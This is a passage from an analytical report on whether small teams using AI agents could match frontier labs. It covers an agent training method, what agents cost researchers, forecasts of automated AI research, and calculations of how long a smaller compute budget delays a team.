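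1. General practice: the model learned from recordings of agents writing code and using tools. Its medal rate rose to 47.0%.
2. Machine-learning practice: it learned from 636 recorded runs by two larger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, on past Kaggle contests and on problems taken from scientific papers. Where a run had peaked and then got much worse, the researchers kept only the part up to the peak. The rate rose to 62.1%.
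3. Reinforcement learning: the model worked on contests itself and earned rewards for its results. The rate rose to 72.7%.

To get enough contests, Du and colleagues built agents that turned old Kaggle competitions into tasks with hidden answers and a scoring program. People checked the 160 tasks at the end and rejected six. The researchers also removed anything that overlapped with the benchmark.

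The main new idea is in the third stage, where MLExpert's training gives a reward after every experiment and applies it to all the decisions since the previous one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward only at the end of a contest, which can take 12 hours, so it is hard to tell which of hundreds of decisions helped. With MLExpert's method, a model could receive four rewards before finishing a contest. Suppose its first script crashes, for a reward of −1. The repaired script runs but scores below medal level, for −0.4. A better version reaches bronze, for 1.2, and the next one is slightly worse but still bronze, for 0.8.

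The timing of the reward seems to explain the difference in results. Starting from the same second-stage model at 62.1%, two standard methods that rewarded only whole runs fell to 56.1% and 60.6%.

The finished model compares well with much larger ones. The first two columns below use the MLExpert scaffold, and the last uses a general one, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for the rest:

| Model | Any medal | Gold medal | Any medal, general scaffold |
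|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (the starting model) | 37.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 45.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 59.1% | 72.7% |

MLExpert keeps most of its advantage over the starting model when run in Claude Code, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a scaffold built for it. The larger open-weight models still win more gold medals, which the overall medal rate doesn't show.

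The model also improved on tasks other than the Kaggle contests that Du and colleagues used to train and test it. It clearly beat the published result on five of ten tasks taken from scientific papers, while the starting model did so on none. On 12 tasks that involved improving one component of an algorithm, its average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425. All of these tasks are scored automatically, so the results have little bearing on open-ended research or on keeping a training run going across thousands of chips.

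The training method may matter as much to a newcomer as the model itself. The starting model and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight, and the paper describes the training procedure, so another group could try to repeat it without any lab's permission. That group would need people who can run reinforcement learning, which is itself part of the talent barrier. But once one group has trained such a model and shared it, everyone else needs only a chip to run it. For engineering that a program can score, newcomers now have access to agents with a minimum level of skill, whatever the frontier labs decide to release.

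### What a researcher's agents cost

OpenAI's figures are the best guide to what heavy use of frontier agents costs. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people being comfortable running many agents while most use them more sparingly. In November, Udinmwen reported that top researchers had bills of $23,000 a day.

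At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, $600 would pay for reading 40 million tokens and writing 4 million. An agent can use that many tokens more easily than a person would, because it rereads its code and notes as it works. The heaviest users also run many agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

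These bills are very recent. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. Willison describes OpenAI's chart as showing that the median levelled off at around $150 to $165 a day into July, then rose to about $600 by late August, more than 40 times Tunguz's March figure. More expensive models would raise the bill even if researchers ran no more agents, so the increase overstates the growth in work done, by an unknown amount.

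OpenAI values usage at the prices it charges customers. It presumably pays less than that to run the chips, but a newcomer has to pay the full price. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median for those who run experiments all day could be higher.

### Ten people for a year

Suppose a team of ten works 250 days a year and uses agents as heavily as OpenAI's staff. Ten junior research scientists at a frontier lab would earn about $3.5 million, at the salary Epoch AI gives. For the training run, the table uses $100 million, roughly what it would cost at late-November rental prices to repeat a run of the size Epoch AI guesses for o1:

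| Agent spending per person per day | Team's cost for a year | Compared with ten junior salaries | Compared with an o1-sized training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (median, August) | $1.5 million | 0.4 times | 1.5% |
| $7,000 (90th percentile, August) | $17.5 million | 5 times | 17.5% |
| $23,000 (top researchers, November) | $57.5 million | 16 times | 57.5% |

Any team that can pay frontier-lab salaries can afford agents at the median rate. At the 90th percentile, agents cost five times as much as the staff, and a start-up would need large investors to sustain that spending for a year. The training run is still the bigger expense in every row of the table. Training one of today's leading models would presumably cost much more than the $100 million listed, since o1 dates from 2024.

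A small team may find it more useful to compare the cost of agents with the cost of its experiments. At $7.19 an hour for a B300 chip, $1.5 million rents about 24 chips for a year and $17.5 million rents about 280. A team that used agents as much as OpenAI's heaviest users do would spend money that could have rented a sizable cluster for experiments.

A newcomer may not need to spend so much. The agents in the main shadow evaluations used $1,130 and $1,235 over six days, or about $200 a day each, compared with about $1,400 a day for Sol. Both agents had money left, so a lack of funds didn't limit them. High spending inside OpenAI is also weak evidence that the extra spending was worthwhile, because its researchers don't pay the bills.

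Small open-weight models can do the routine work for less. Renting one B300 chip for 24 hours costs about $173, and a model the size of MLExpert could probably serve several agents from it. Four chips would cost the team about $250,000 a year, a sixth of what it would pay at OpenAI's median rate. The team could then save the expensive models for problems the small one can't solve, but it would need someone who can tell which problems those are.

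## Forecasts of when a small team could match a frontier lab

OpenAI has set a date for building an automated AI researcher, and several groups of forecasters have put dates or odds on related events. Most of these forecasts concern what happens inside frontier labs. Forecasting when a team of ten could match a lab also requires assumptions about which agents the team can use, how many chips it has, and whether it wants to match an old model or the current best.

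### Tiny companies worth $10 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 panel survey that asked about very small teams but measured their success by company value. The panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave an even chance by the end of 2032, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) by 2033, and the median member of the public by 2031. All three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

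A five-person company worth $10 billion would be worth $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the figure for leading AI companies when the survey began. It could sell a product built on a rented model instead of training its own, so the forecast is mostly about whether agents can replace staff, which is the most modest sense of "matching" a lab. Such a company could probably raise the $100 million that a training run of o1's estimated size would cost, but not the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute.

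The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% at the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

### OpenAI's target of March 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced two goals, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first goal by its own measurements and is making strong progress on the second. The intern carries out well-defined tasks. Fortune describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, though OpenAI still intends people to supervise it.

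OpenAI chose the target date for its automated researcher, defines the terms and judges whether it has succeeded, so the target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast. However, company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found these leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If OpenAI's remaining 18 months stretched by the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031, though this applies a pattern from six-month predictions to a period three times as long.

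Even if OpenAI meets the target, outsiders may not get the system in March 2028. OpenAI could keep it for internal use, or release it with restrictions like those Anthropic put on Fable 5. OpenAI also expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. A newcomer with an excellent automated researcher would have few chips for it to use.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

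The best-known forecast of automated AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Its supporting *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It defines a superhuman AI researcher the same way, but for the job of the best human AI researcher. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

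The AI Futures Project now uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the group published a simple way to calculate the date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

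The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would move the date to 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which with his other inputs gives late 2027. Two other methods, based on METR's time horizon and on company revenue, gave dates similar to his. The group found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the inputs it picked for all three methods.

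Three months later the forecasts moved again, largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

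| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation across Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the outcomes that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

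Most of the methods rely on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Its lower estimate of the pace would make AI's contribution about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. However, the group's 2026 revisions have all moved towards earlier dates. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

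A Superhuman AI Researcher would remove the talent barrier for the company that built it. A small team would benefit only if it could use the same system, and "cheaply enough to run many copies" means cheap for a frontier lab. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the system would probably first make that lab harder to catch. Theft is one exception, because they think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In that case, the know-how would reach a rival state long before it reached a team of ten.

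### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about effective compute (METR 2025). Effective compute accounts for both the amount of compute a model uses and the efficiency of its methods. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need only half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute is four times as high.

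The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' estimate barely changed (20.5%), but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Neither group thought AI beating people on RE-Bench would be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027.

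The survey's sample was tiny, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The odds are also old, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than experts had. METR now estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its earlier pace and would not be surprised if it were moving at three times that earlier pace. This estimate covers one company and uses a benchmark index, so it doesn't answer the survey's question, but the 8% odds now look low.

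Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that post-training was the most likely source of faster progress. Advances in post-training would be better for a newcomer than advances in compute, because a post-training method is easier to copy than a data centre. The newcomer would still need the frontier lab to publish the method, or agents good enough to rediscover it.

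### When research teams might stop growing

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, instead predicts when research teams will start to shrink. The paper models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and members who carry out the work. AI makes research cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it and needs more members, but AI also does a growing share of the tasks, which reduces the number needed.

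Suppose AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and output depends on the amount of work done as strongly as in Fourie's benchmark. When AI does half of the tasks, the laboratory employs 2.2 times as many members as at the start. Employment peaks at 6.5 times the starting level when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls to 2.5 times at 99% and to zero when AI can do everything except lead.

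Fourie derives his dates by comparing METR's time horizon with the length of a typical research task, which he puts at 2 to 24 hours. His median estimate is that the peak comes when AI can cover 91% of tasks. If the typical task takes seven hours, that requires a horizon of about 70 hours under his formula. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it would reach 70 hours around the end of 2026. Fourie's full simulation puts the peak at a median of early 2027, with a 90% interval from mid-2026 to early 2028. Allowing for slow adoption moves the median to mid-2028. If laboratories never hand over more than a fixed share of the tasks AI could do, with that limit set between 80% and 100%, the peak occurs in only half of the simulations.

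These dates apply to fields where software could eventually do all the work except the leader's. Fourie will test the dates on algebra and number theory and on theoretical computer science, using papers published up to the end of 2029. AI research is not among the seven fields he expects to peak first. He found no detectable effect of AI on team size in his data up to 2025, which he attributes to researchers having barely started using agents.

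Fourie's model also has no separate limit on experiment compute, which matters far more in AI research than in pure mathematics. A smaller team could therefore do the same mathematics without being able to train the same AI model. Before the peak, agents in Fourie's model make it worthwhile for a good laboratory to hire more people, which is the opposite of what newcomers hope for.

### How many years a smaller budget costs

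A team's compute gives a more direct way to estimate when it could match a lab. Suppose a frontier lab trains a model today and a follower has a tenth as much compute. The follower has to wait until better methods cut the compute needed for that model to a tenth. If the amount falls threefold every year, then:

years to wait = log(10) / log(3) = 2.1

A team with a hundredth of the lab's compute waits twice as long, about 4.2 years.

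Threefold is an assumption, but it is close to the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues of how quickly training methods improve, and to the 2.8-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The rate is lower for pre-training alone, especially in small models. Other rates give these waits:

| Yearly improvement | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training methods for small models) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
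| 2.5-fold (pre-training methods for frontier-sized models) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold (training methods overall) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4.2-fold (the same, with chips also giving 1.4 times as much per dollar each year) | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 15.6-fold (methods improving 2.5 times as fast as before) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The last row uses the middle of Cotra's range for how much faster methods are improving at Anthropic. At that speed, one year brings as much improvement as 2.5 years did before, so a threefold yearly improvement becomes 3^2.5, or about 15.6-fold.

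Agents can raise the rate of improvement, which is the 3 in the formula. A small team benefits only if it learns the better methods or its own agents find them. Agents don't give the team more chips, so they don't change the 10.

Agents can also help a team that would waste much of its compute. The formula assumes that the follower trains as competently as the lab. If inexperience makes a team's training five times less efficient, its tenth of the lab's compute is equivalent to only a fiftieth, and the wait grows from 2.1 years to 3.6. The extra year and a half is the delay caused by the talent barrier. Agents that could do all the work of the lab's engineers and researchers would remove that delay, but the team would still have to wait 2.1 years.

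Distillation also shortens the wait. A fivefold saving in compute would cut it to about eight months.

Chinese developers provide a rough check on the formula. In August the AI Futures Project considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute and put its models about seven months behind the best American ones. The formula gives a wait of 1.9 years for 12% of the compute, and a longer one for any single Chinese company, since it has only part of the country's total. Distillation could explain much of the difference. Growing compute budgets probably explain some of the rest, because the formula assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed.

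### Old models stay put, but the frontier moves

A small team would need longer to match a lab's future models than its current one, because the lab keeps improving. Suppose the lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. The lab's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, while that of a team with a fixed budget grows only threefold. If the team starts with a tenth of the lab's compute, it would match today's best model in 2.1 years but would need 6.6 years to match the model the lab will have two years from now.

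The team does much better if it can keep raising its budget to a tenth of the lab's. The next table compares the two cases and adds what happens if agents speed up the improvement of methods to 15.6-fold a year:

| Follower's budget and methods | Time to match today's best model | Lag behind the lab's model of two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, shared methods | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
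| Always a tenth of the lab's budget, shared methods | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Always a tenth, and agents speed up methods for everyone | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Always a tenth, and only the lab gets the faster methods | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |

In the third row, the lag shrinks to under seven months because the lab now takes less time to increase its effective compute tenfold. The follower is no closer in ability, since the lab still has ten times as much effective compute. The follower fares worst in the last row, where two years of private improvements leave the lab with about 270 times the follower's effective compute instead of ten times.

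Lab budgets cannot grow fourfold a year for long, and once they stop growing, a team with a fixed budget falls no further behind as long as it learns the same methods. Still, the calculation explains why forecasts of when a small team could match a frontier lab vary so much, depending on which model the team has to match. A team with enough money and know-how might soon be able to match a lab's 2024 model, but when it could match the best model of 2028 depends mostly on whether its budget keeps growing and whether the lab's methods spread.

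### What divided the experts

How much agents speed up the leading labs depends on how far automation can go. Experts split on this question at a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, which Toner and colleagues described in a report the following January. The report sets out four possible paths, and each would leave a small team in a different position:

- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. The labs with the most chips pull away, although outsiders could rebuild old models quickly if the methods leaked or the labs published them.
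- Fizzle: AI also does more and more of the research, but the results are not enough to keep progress accelerating, and abilities level off fairly early. Followers catch up because the frontier hardly moves.
- Amdahl's law: AI never learns to do some of the work, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres. A newcomer still has to find people who can do it.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. The talent barrier moves instead of disappearing, and staff at the frontier labs would presumably be the first to learn the new work.

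The experts disagreed about whether the tasks AI has already automated are representative of the rest. If they are, today's progress should carry over to harder work. If AI automated them first because they are unusually easy to describe and check, progress could be rapid at first and then stall on the remaining tasks. They also disagreed about whether scarce compute would hold research back and how far beyond human ability AI could go.

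Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results that favour the other. At the time of the workshop, for instance, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict sudden improvement once the tools were fixed.

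Even so, the participants wanted better measurements. One proposal is to track how quickly AI progresses through a series of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. In January, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills. InnovationEval and TASTE now test parts of them, and agents have so far done much worse on these tests than on engineering.

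Other indicators would have to come from inside the companies, such as how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, how large the tasks are that staff delegate, and how fast effective compute is growing. Hiring is another indicator, since a lab that stopped recruiting junior engineers but kept recruiting research scientists would probably expect to automate engineering first. Hiring could change late, because a lab might sideline its staff first, and the change would be hard to interpret. People with up to a year's experience already made up only 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, and some panellists blamed the wider economy instead of AI.

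For a small team, the most useful item on the list is the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those it releases. Toner and colleagues expect that a highly automated lab might keep its best model private for longer, and that open-weight models might then fall further behind. They also expect compute to become a bigger advantage, because a lab with more chips could run more automated researchers. If the gap widened while the labs' progress accelerated, the situation would most closely match the last row of the table.
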